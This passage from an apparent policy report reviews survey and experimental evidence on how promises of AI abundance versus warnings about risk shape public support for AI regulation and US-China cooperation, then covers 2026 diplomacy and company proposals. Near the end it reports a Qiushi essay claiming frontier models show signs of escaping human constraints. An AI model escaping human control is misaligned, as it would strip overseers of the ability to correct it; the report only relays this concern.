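*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar experiment from December 2025, with 14,239 people in seven countries. Its proposals for regulating AI varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Participants chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The preference for international rules was about a quarter as large, although it was stronger for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing.

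That small average preference for international rules came from Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules. So international rules were less popular in the two countries whose participation would matter most. People there may not oppose international rules, since even the lower-rated kinds of proposal scored above the midpoint of the scale on average across the seven countries.

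The 12-point gap suggests that stressing how much AI could produce may be a poor way to win support for an agreement. When people had to choose a goal for the rules, they favored safety over innovation overall, though the preference was modest in India and too small to be reliable in China. But this result doesn't directly test an abundance framing, which describes what AI will bring rather than what a policy is for. To keep such descriptions constant, the study gave everyone the same balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. A person could expect AI to bring great wealth and want safety rules for that reason.

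### What benefit messages do to support for regulation

Short messages about AI's benefits have had modest effects on support for the technology. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes a March 2020 experiment in which 1,936 US adults were given a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence claiming that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a sentence claiming that it could bring many dangers and might end humanity, and another group read both.

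Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 with no sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was reliable. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to those who read neither. Outside the laboratory, a message about abundance would likewise have to compete with warnings, though Bingaman and colleagues could not confirm that a second message cancels the first. Pictures seemed to strengthen the effect of a matching sentence. Support ranged from 2.70 when the hopeful sentence appeared with images of the assistants Alexa and Siri to 2.22 when the frightening one appeared with AI villains from films.

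A more recent experiment, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), measured support for AI separately from support for governing it. It assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text, a negative text or nothing. The positive text described how AI could save energy, especially in buildings, and help monitor the environment. The negative one described AI's electricity use and carbon emissions. The table shows the change each text produced compared with reading nothing. The first four scales run from −100 to 100.

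| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not reliable) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not reliable) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Stated intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (not reliable) | −9.3 |

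According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the full results are less certain. The researchers had predicted a drop and used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it counts only changes in the predicted direction. The result still narrowly missed the usual standard (p = 0.069), and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. When the positive text came from a news outlet, support fell by 6.0 points. That drop passed the one-sided test (p = 0.034) but would have narrowly failed the more common two-sided test.

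The best estimate is still that the positive text slightly reduced support for regulation, which fits the other results. The negative text raised support, leaving the two groups of readers almost 10 points apart. The positive text made people about 20 points more optimistic about AI and the environment but only 4 points less supportive of regulation. Support averaged about 42 among people who read nothing, so readers of the positive text were still clearly in favor.

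The positive text also had a narrower effect, changing beliefs about AI and the environment but not about AI and humanity, while the negative text affected both. Brodeur and colleagues think this may be because the positive text focused on buildings and the negative one was about AI in general. A broad promise of abundance might therefore affect more opinions than an example about heating. But bad news may simply affect more beliefs than good news, in which case a promise of abundance would change fewer opinions than an equally broad warning.

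Whether a text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. This is mild evidence that Zhang and Dafoe's results didn't depend on who was speaking, although Musk and Hawking had far stronger public reputations than an unnamed scientist.

### Why people can like AI more and want less governance

A message can reduce support for regulation by making the problem look smaller. If people want environmental rules for AI companies because they think AI harms the environment, evidence that AI saves energy gives them less reason to want those rules. An abundance framing need not have this effect, because people can be told that AI will create enormous wealth without being told that it is safe.

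A promise of abundance from AI could, however, make governance look more expensive. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo used large samples in six countries in 2024 to test arguments about AI's risks, the costs of regulation and alternatives to government action. All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation, but arguments about costs reduced it most in most policy areas. A promise that AI will soon make everyone rich can act as an argument about costs even if it never mentions regulation, because it implies that a year's delay means a year without those riches.

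Whether this reduces support for an agreement depends on what people think the agreement protects. Suppose a person expects AI to bring benefits worth B every year. An agreement would delay them by one year, which costs B. It would also reduce by 2 percentage points the chance of a disaster that ends the benefits permanently. If the person cares about the next T years, the agreement saves 0.02 × T × B on average, so its overall value is

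B × (0.02T − 1)

For someone who looks 100 years ahead, this equals B, and a message that doubles B doubles the case for the agreement. For someone who looks 20 years ahead, it equals −0.6B, and the same message makes the agreement look twice as bad. The two views divide at 50 years. A person who sees no risk of disaster opposes the agreement whatever the horizon, and opposes it more strongly after hearing about abundance. (The example ignores the lives a disaster might cost, which are a reason to sign however large B is.)

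The same text could therefore persuade one reader and put off another, so an experiment that reported only the average could find no effect. Abundance framing may also be more likely to help when people see the danger as serious, because an agreement then looks like a way to protect the promised wealth. Zhang and Dafoe's Hawking article described both a danger and a hope, but it didn't promise a specific benefit that an agreement would protect.

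The effect should also depend on the form of cooperation, since a treaty limiting development delays the benefits and an agreement to share them does not. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the positive text raised support for subsidies, which spread the technology, and seems to have lowered support for regulation, which constrains it. The increase was more than three times as large as the apparent decrease. By analogy, an abundance framing might make people more supportive of benefit sharing or a joint AI project and less supportive of a treaty with strict limits.

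### Warnings about jobs, extinction and bias

Campaigners have put more effort into testing warnings than promises. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and chose the most and least compelling. The messages covered children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

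This makes it harder to argue for cooperation from shared danger, because extinction is the clearest example of a danger that rivals share. Job losses are easier to imagine, but a government can respond to them at home with taxes or training, without a treaty. The theme that moves most people to act may therefore do little to build support for international agreements.

However, the method measures only which messages people prefer, and these may not be the ones that change minds. The most popular message might only repeat what people already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that read no messages, and they did not ask about support for any agreement. All 18 messages were about risks, so the results can't show whether a promise of shared wealth would have done better than a warning.

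The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments that were better suited to measuring persuasion. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the institute ran three surveys with a total of 7,867 US adults. It assigned some people to read a short message for at least 30 seconds and others to read nothing, then measured their understanding of AI and support for policies to prevent harm from it. The messages were about bias in AI systems, for example in health care and policing, so the results are not direct evidence about treaties or rival countries.

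The FrameWorks Institute recommends explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public, instead of telling stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. This approach presents the benefits of AI as the result of deliberate choices, which is relevant to abundance framing because people have less reason to want rules if they are told that AI will produce abundance by itself.

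Some survey evidence is more favorable to messages about shared benefits. Li's (2026) study of trust across geopolitical rivals, *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, found that people who see AI as good for society, and who support international cooperation, have more trust in a wide range of actors, including rival countries. Li suggests that stories about shared benefits and collaboration may help reduce gaps in trust. But this finding is a correlation, and in the UK priming experiment, predictions based on the correlations would have been wrong. People who expect AI to benefit society may be more trusting in general, in which case persuading others of the benefits would not make them trust China.

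## When promises of abundance are disbelieved

Suppose the head of an AI company tells Americans that AI will soon make every country rich, so the United States should sign an agreement with China. Half the audience already supported the agreement. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways the speech could fail.

| Result | Support for the agreement | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire | Falls from 50% to 44% | Perhaps nothing |
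| No effect | Stays at 50% | Nothing |
| Lost trust | Stays at 50% | Fewer people believe the executive's next statement |
| Change on the wrong question | Stays at 50% | More people want AI companies to move faster |

Only the fall in support is really a "backfire", though people use the word loosely for all of these. A survey that covered only the agreement couldn't distinguish between a speech that did nothing, one that damaged the speaker's reputation and one that made people keener on AI. Campaigners would need to know which had happened, because a new speaker might repair lost trust but wouldn't help if the audience had believed the speech and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The text about AI saving energy may have had this last effect, since it seemed to make readers slightly less supportive of regulation.

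### Facts rarely backfire

The fear that persuasion strengthens opponents' views comes in large part from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Participants read news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the same reaction among more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, including polarized ones where backfire seemed most likely, and none caused it. In an interview with Poynter (2016), they said that people across the political spectrum had generally moved at least part of the way toward the facts. Political loyalty still mattered, since people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other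 side.

Nyhan wrote in 2021 that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often fades or gives way to misleading claims from politicians and the media. With Reifler, Wood and Porter, he found that Donald Trump's supporters accepted corrections of his claims without liking him any less.

These results are more useful for explaining what the United States already gains from trade than for promising abundance. Official statistics can't confirm or refute a forecast about 2040, so listeners have to rely much more on their opinion of the speaker. Still, researchers have found it hard to produce backfire on purpose, so the safer guess is that a disbelieved promise leaves support for an agreement unchanged.

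### Which ideal futures people will work for

In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked 595 people in eight studies to imagine society in 2050 after a change such as success against climate change, legal marijuana or more power for a religious group. Participants predicted how that society would differ from today's, for example in crime, technology and people's character. Only their predictions about benevolence (how warm and moral people would be) were consistently linked to their support for the change today.

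In the blog post *What About The Future Matters?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes more detailed results. People were somewhat more supportive of a change if they expected it to reduce problems such as crime, poverty and disease, but this link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for benevolence. Expected scientific and social development was reliably linked to support in only one of the eight studies.

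Hanson was not happy with the statistics, and there are other reasons for caution. The studies averaged about 74 people each, and at that size a correlation must reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant. If people think ending poverty would make their neighbors kinder, adjusting for kindness may hide part of the appeal of ending poverty. And someone who already wants marijuana legalized may predict, for that reason, that legalization would make society nicer.

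According to *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics*, a 2025 review, people often expect the future to bring greater human capabilities but weaker communities. Anyone who promises them abundance by forecasting extraordinary technology is therefore describing roughly what they already expect, without addressing the loss of community they fear.

In *Greens or Space Invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues tested a future of abundance directly. Fernando's group had already published experiments in 2018 in which people described their ideal society. In one experiment with 201 Americans, people who wrote these descriptions rated their willingness to take civic action, such as volunteering for change, at 4.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 for people who had no writing task. They also became less satisfied with society as it was, but their wish to escape into daydreams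 did not reliably change.

Another of the 2018 experiments, with 197 Americans, varied the order of the task. Describing an ideal society and then the real one increased willingness to act, but the reverse order did not. Describing only the ideal society had about the same effect as describing it first, perhaps because people compare an ideal with reality without being asked to.

For the later research, the group wrote its own descriptions of ideal societies. The "green" city had clean energy, thriving wildlife and just enough for nobody to be poor. The "sci-fi" city had immense energy, robots that met almost every desire, and material wealth for everyone. The table shows average answers on a scale of 1 to 7 from an experiment with 288 people, some of whom described an ordinary day instead.

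| Measure | Green city | Sci-fi city | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the society | 5.54 | 4.25 | Not asked |
| Belief that ordinary people can help bring it about | 5.12 | 4.43 | Not asked |
| Intention to take environmental action | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Commitment to improving the economy | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.09 |

Compared with an ordinary day, the sci-fi city did not reliably raise or lower any goal or intention the researchers measured, including commitment to the economy. People rated their liking for it barely above the midpoint of the scale, although the text promised wealth to everyone.

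Environmental action is an unfair test because only the green text was about the environment. An earlier experiment with 124 people measured a more general wish to change the world for the better and found almost no difference between the green city (5.13) and the sci-fi city (5.08). Both averages were higher than the 4.73 for an ordinary day, but not reliably so. The researchers' case against the sci-fi city relies more on a second comparison. People who liked the green city more also wanted change more, while liking the sci-fi city made no clear difference. The signs in their manuscript's table for the larger experiment fit this account only if the two cities were coded the opposite way from the text's description. This looks like a labeling error, but it is a reason to be cautious about the result.

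Fernando and colleagues suggest that people think technological progress will happen anyway and that ordinary citizens have little part in it. People are likely to react the same way to a promise that AI will bring abundance. But voters can demand or reject an AI agreement, and a message could include that point. The experiments didn't test whether giving people a role would make the sci-fi city message effective.

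Sweeping visions may also appeal to some voters more than others. Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues found in *Utopianism and Politics* that Americans toward the liberal and conservative ends of the spectrum think about ideal societies somewhat more than centrists do.

### Enjoying the future in advance

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has long argued that pleasant fantasies can make it harder to achieve what people imagine, because those who vividly imagine success get some of the satisfaction early and feel less need to work for it. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) tested this by having 164 female students imagine wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the others questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which the researchers used as a sign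 of energy, fell by 1.7 points in the group that imagined being admired and rose by 0.2 in the group that questioned the shoes. The difference was small, and the experiment did not involve politics.

*Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded* (Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen, 2013) is more relevant. Participants read about a crisis and imagined its solution, either in the most positive terms or as factually as possible. They then received a small or large request for help. The first two rows of the table concern pain medicine for Sierra Leone, and the others concern flooding after a hurricane, where participants could fund sandbags by watching advertisements.

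| Request | Agreed after positive fantasy | Agreed after factual description |
|---|---|---|
| Donate $1 | 75% | 55% |
| Donate $25 | 5% | 29% |
| Watch advertisements for 5 minutes | 91% | 84% |
| Watch advertisements for 60 minutes | 45% | 65% |

Fantasy reduced agreement to the large requests but not the small ones. The difference was large for the $25 request, but the groups were small. One of 20 people agreed after the fantasy, and six of 21 after the factual description. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.09, compared with the reported 0.03. The difference for the 60-minute request was also not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). The results of all three experiments in the paper are in the same direction, but in each the evidence that the size of the request mattered is borderline. Participants did not have to keep their promises, so the results measure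 stated support.

*Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses* applies the idea more boldly, linking optimistic language to later economic decline. This adds little, because American presidents have given only about two dozen inaugural addresses since the New Deal began, and a great many things besides a president's optimism might accompany a weak economy.

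Oettingen's results seem to conflict with the 2018 experiments, in which imagining an ideal society made people more willing to act. One possible reason is that Fernando's participants chose the ideal themselves and compared it with a society they found lacking, while Oettingen's were told to dwell on the pleasure of a problem already solved. The effort required may also matter. It is easy to report civic intentions half a point higher on a scale, and Kappes and colleagues expect positive fantasies to help with easy tasks such as collecting signatures.

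If that explanation is right, an abundance framing could raise support for an AI treaty in a poll and still leave people less willing to accept the sacrifices it requires. This would be a problem for a treaty that delays new medicines or raises prices, but it should not be for a hotline, which requires almost nothing of citizens. The prediction is an inference from charity requests, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI.

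### Who is promising, and who expects to gain

The best-known promises of AI abundance come from people who sell AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) of shared prosperity on a scale that seems unimaginable today. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

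Amodei's essay also says that he had previously written little about such benefits because he worried that AI companies would sound like propagandists if they discussed them, and that the subject seemed too much like science fiction. He proposed that a coalition of democracies first secure a lead in AI, then share the benefits with a growing number of countries in return for their support. American readers may see this as generous, but Chinese readers could reasonably see it as a race in which abundance is the reward for accepting defeat.

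Distrust of such promises need not involve any bias. Suppose a listener thinks an executive is equally likely to be a frank forecaster or a salesman. She believes that a frank forecaster would promise enormous wealth one time in five, and a salesman four times in five. After hearing the promise, she should put the chance that the executive is frank at

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20 percent

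Her trust has dropped from 50 to 20 percent because a salesman would be expected to make that promise. A statement against the speaker's interest has the opposite effect. If frank executives were four times as likely as salesmen to ask for inspections of their own laboratories, hearing such a request would raise her trust from 50 to 80 percent.

The 2026 polls asked only about related things, so it is harder to establish whether the public believes the promises. The widespread distrust of AI company leaders in Quinnipiac's poll suggests that many Americans would discount what those leaders say. But a person can distrust Altman and still think he is right about how much wealth is coming. The people in Politico's poll who didn't want development to continue for the sake of its benefits may have doubted those benefits, or believed in them but thought the risks were greater.

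People can also believe that AI will create great wealth but doubt that it will be shared. Pew found that about half of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, which suggests that doubts about sharing are common. Drexler's argument for cooperation depends on each side trusting that it would receive its share. People who expect the wealth but not the sharing have a strong reason to want their side to win, whereas those who think the whole forecast is hype have little reason to fear a rival's success.

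### A poll about another kind of abundance

In American politics, "abundance" also refers to a program for building more housing, energy and infrastructure, largely by removing rules that slow construction. It became prominent in 2025 with a book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. A poll about this program is often cited as evidence that abundance messages lose, although it is not a program for AI.

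Demand Progress' *Poll Results* (2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,200 registered voters. The abundance message described the big problem as "bottlenecks" in producing housing, energy, roads and bridges. It attributed these to well-intended regulations that organized interest groups and community groups exploit to slow things down, and called for pushing back against those groups. The populist message described the big problem as corporations with "way too much power" that block public investment and raise prices, and called for holding them accountable.

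Voters also judged three shorter messages. The table shows how each message would affect their willingness to vote for a candidate who used it.

| Message | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Full abundance message | 43.5% | 29.6% |
| Full populist message | 55.6% | 24.2% |
| Short: get money out of politics, break up monopolies, fight corruption | 81.6% | 8.4% |
| Short: reduce regulations that hold back government and business | 47.7% | 33.8% |
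| Short: all of these together | 72.2% | 13.5% |

When respondents were asked which full argument they agreed with more, 43 percent chose the populist one and 29 percent the abundance one. Democrats preferred populism by 59 to 17 percent, while Republicans preferred abundance by 44 to 25 percent. More people said abundance would attract their vote than said it would put them off, so it was not unpopular in itself.

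Common Dreams (2025) reported that Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against corporate power, said it had described abundance generously and in the language that abundance supporters use. Common Dreams' opinion article *Economic Populism Not Neoliberal Abundance Is the Best Path to Defeating Trumpism* argues that if the message isn't compelling, the message is to blame, not the poll. Critics replied that candidates can campaign against both concentrated corporate power and red tape. Even Senator Chris Murphy, who wants Democrats to embrace economic populism, called the comparison a "weird juxtaposition", according to the Miami Herald.

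The critics have the better case. Both of the longer messages offered voters affordable clean energy, housing and infrastructure, and they differed mainly in whom they blamed. The populist message blamed big corporations, while the other blamed community groups and environmental rules. The short messages were no better matched, because hardly anyone favors corruption, while many people like some regulations. The poll is decent evidence that voters would rather blame corporations than regulations, but not that they dislike the prospect of plenty, which neither message described in detail.

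Other tests also come from organizations with a stake in the answer. Consumer Watchdog's *Breaking Through on Affordability Survey Memo* (2025) found that an abundance-style focus on cutting red tape had some appeal, but less than a populist economic message. Inclusive Abundance's *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance* instead uses research by the polling firm Blue Rose Research to argue for combining the two messages.

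The poll result most relevant to AI is probably that blaming corporations was popular. Promises of AI abundance usually come from large companies or depend on them, so people who think such companies keep prices high to protect their profits already have a reason to doubt that the wealth will reach them. But the poll did not mention AI, and choosing between candidates is different from judging an agreement with China.

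### Smaller promises

A government might persuade more people with a narrower promise than that AI will end scarcity. It could say, for example, that a joint US-Chinese project will publish its results on a particular disease within two years, free for either country to use. People could picture the benefit, see why China's use of the results would leave Americans no worse off, and check whether the results were published on time.

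Some evidence from work on climate change supports this. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* reports that stressing side benefits such as stronger communities and greater well-being increases support for climate action. Paul Bain gave a local example in Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013): campaigners in conservative Salina, Kansas, persuaded residents to save energy by talking about improving the city rather than about climate change. This example is a single success story with no comparison town.

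Visible progress may also help. In another of Kappes and colleagues' experiments, 133 students could volunteer for the charity sending medicine to Sierra Leone. When the charity had achieved little, students who had fantasized about success offered an average of 0.06 hours a week, while those who had done an unrelated task offered 0.64. When it had already made significant progress, the two groups offered nearly the same amount of time (0.56 and 0.58 hours).

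A promise that people can check also gives a distrusted speaker a way to regain trust. The listener now puts the chance that the executive is frank at 20 percent. Suppose she thinks frank people keep 90 percent of their short-term promises and salesmen keep 30 percent. One kept promise should raise her trust to 43 percent, and a second to 69 percent. But a broken promise is just as visible, and if the first one failed, her trust should fall from 20 percent to about 3 percent. A forecast about 2040 can't be checked for years, so in the meantime it can't raise or lower her trust.

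Americans are more willing to share medical research than AI research with Chinese companies, which suggests that medicine would be a good place to start. But people who welcome a joint medical project may still not want limits on AI. No experiment appears to have tested whether a concrete shared benefit is a more persuasive argument for international cooperation on AI than a sweeping one.

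## Whether officials and experts think differently from the public

Most of the experiments described so far tested ordinary citizens. But officials negotiate AI agreements, and company leaders decide how fast to build AI systems. A message that doesn't persuade voters might still persuade a national security adviser, or the other way round. Hardly anyone has tested messages about AI cooperation on officials or company leaders, so the best guide is research on whether elites and the public respond alike to messages on other subjects.

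### The same experiments on elites and on the public

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) draws on studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Kertzer compared how strongly 162 experimental treatments affected each group. The effects differed significantly in 39 cases, but about eight significant differences would be expected by chance even if the groups never really differed. After he corrected for multiple tests, 19 differences remained, or 12 percent of the total.

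That suggests findings about the public usually carry over, but it may overstate how often they do, because two groups also respond alike when a treatment affects neither of them, and this seems to have happened often. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) removed 23 treatments that were placebos, had nothing to do with politics or were otherwise unsuitable, and merged similar ones from the same study. It then looked separately at the treatments that had changed people's answers.

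| Treatments compared | Number | Elites and public differed, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's full set | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| After removals and merging | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Treatments that significantly affected the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| Treatments that significantly affected elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

Suppose 70 of 100 messages have no effect on elites or the public. The two groups respond the same way to those 70, so if they respond differently to 12 of the 100, they differ on 40 percent of the 30 messages that have an effect.

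The last two rows probably exaggerate the gap, though. Some of the elite samples had 50 people or fewer, and experiments that small tend to exaggerate any effect they detect, which makes the effect on elites look different from the effect on the public. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions. The true rate for messages that work is presumably between 12 and 63 percent, a range too wide to be much help in planning a campaign. A difference in these comparisons can also mean only that one group moved further than the other, so it doesn't suggest that elites would react in the opposite direction.

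Kertzer's evidence on opinions is more useful. He compared the answers of 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the American public in twelve rounds of surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from demographic differences between leaders and the public, and less of it from leaders' expertise. However, a correlation does not detect a uniform gap, so it would still be perfect if support for every treaty were 20 points higher among leaders than among the public.

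If the same is true of AI, demographic patterns in public opinion give some idea of what American officials think. Officials tend to be older and better educated than the average citizen. Older Americans hold weaker zero-sum beliefs but care more about US leadership in AI, and graduates are less likely to see trade as zero-sum. A typical official might therefore already accept the abundance framing's claim that AI can enrich both China and the United States, and still badly want the United States to be ahead. This is a guess from averages, and it leaves out what officials learn from intelligence reports or from being responsible for a country's defense.

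### The few direct surveys

No one appears to have asked officials in the United States, China and Europe the same survey questions about AI rivalry and cooperation. Officials are hard to recruit everywhere, especially in China.

Researchers who build AI have answered more surveys. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They trusted international and scientific organizations a lot to shape AI in the public interest, and had little trust in national militaries or Chinese technology companies. Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, by contrast, had about as much confidence in the US military to develop AI as in university researchers. The gap between experts and the public looks large, but part of it may reflect nationality, because the researchers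 came from many countries. The researchers also answered in 2019, and trusting an international body doesn't imply wanting a treaty with China.

Evidence on politicians mostly concerns domestic politics. The political scientist Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. The finding about threat resembles Roberts and Davidai's result that feeling threatened strengthens the belief that a rival's gain is one's own loss. It suggests that politicians are also prone to this reaction, although a rival party is a very different opponent from a rival country.

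### What the two governments have said and done

Officials' public statements are weaker evidence of what they believe, because they choose their words for an audience. A negotiator may talk about mutual benefit out of politeness, and a president may talk about winning because voters like it. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative, just as a donation reveals more than a survey answer.

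In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which described the United States as racing to achieve "global dominance" in AI. *Winning the Race* also promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, all at once, and presented this abundance as the prize for the winner. Officials who already talk this way can accept any claim about how much wealth AI will create without becoming more willing to share the technology.

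Fourteen months later, the same administration agreed to talk with China about AI. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the results of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. They include an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House described the dialogue in nearly the same words but called the technology "super intelligence". Neither side made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit mattered anyway, because the new working groups could help keep disputes from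 escalating.

The first exchange had already taken place that month as part of trade talks, according to a briefing by China's commerce ministry reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade negotiators are used to looking for deals that benefit both sides, so this setting might encourage positive-sum thinking. But it might also tempt each government to treat safety measures as something to exchange for lower tariffs.

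US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on November 10. As The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Both reasons concern danger, and the second fits the research on people who overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are, since a misunderstanding can cause a conflict that neither side wants. But in September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

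### What came of the November round

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In Xinhua's Russian-language account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi spoke of mutual benefit when discussing trade and of preventing risks when discussing AI.

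The main result on AI was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then narrowed this to "major" military actions. A single drone strike might count as a military decision but not as a major action. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding covers more than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer.

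It is unclear whether officials also held the separate November round of the AI dialogue. On November 24, five days after the leaders met, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article about what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as scheduled for that month. Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced a session or published anything on shared testing methods, though Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

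The costlier actions of those weeks were competitive. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centers. This may cost American companies sales and rental income. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In the interview that AsiaOne carried, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that competition had nothing to do with keeping humans in charge of weapons.

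He may be right. The two governments are cooperating where an accident would hurt both and competing where one could gain on the other, as the theory of relative gains would predict. So far, though, their cooperation consists of a communication channel and an undefined promise about weapons. Neither measure requires either country to slow down, so they are little evidence of how either would react to a treaty that did.

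### Warnings from Beijing and from the companies

In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

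The essay describes a danger to everyone, but a country that is behind has another reason to stress such dangers, because a general slowdown would shrink the leader's advantage. Like the suspicious voters in Ali and colleagues' model, an American official could read the essay as a sincere warning, a bargaining position or both. The essay would be stronger evidence of sincerity if China also accepted a burden, such as inspections of its laboratories.

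Two proposals from American companies appeared on November 30. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The training delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

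Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal that day, The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI gives up nothing unless others agree, and agreement depends on a measure that everyone trusts. They suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, but four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this measure would be easy to game.

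Altman and Amodei had both written at length about the abundance AI could bring, but they cited AI's dangers when they argued for restraint. Perhaps they think danger is the more persuasive argument, and it is also the more logical one, since abundance alone is no reason to slow down. National advantage still limits what the companies can do, because Chinese laboratories could catch up if only American ones accepted a limit. A company might therefore sincerely want restraint but refuse to go first.

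### Whether talk of a race makes the race worse

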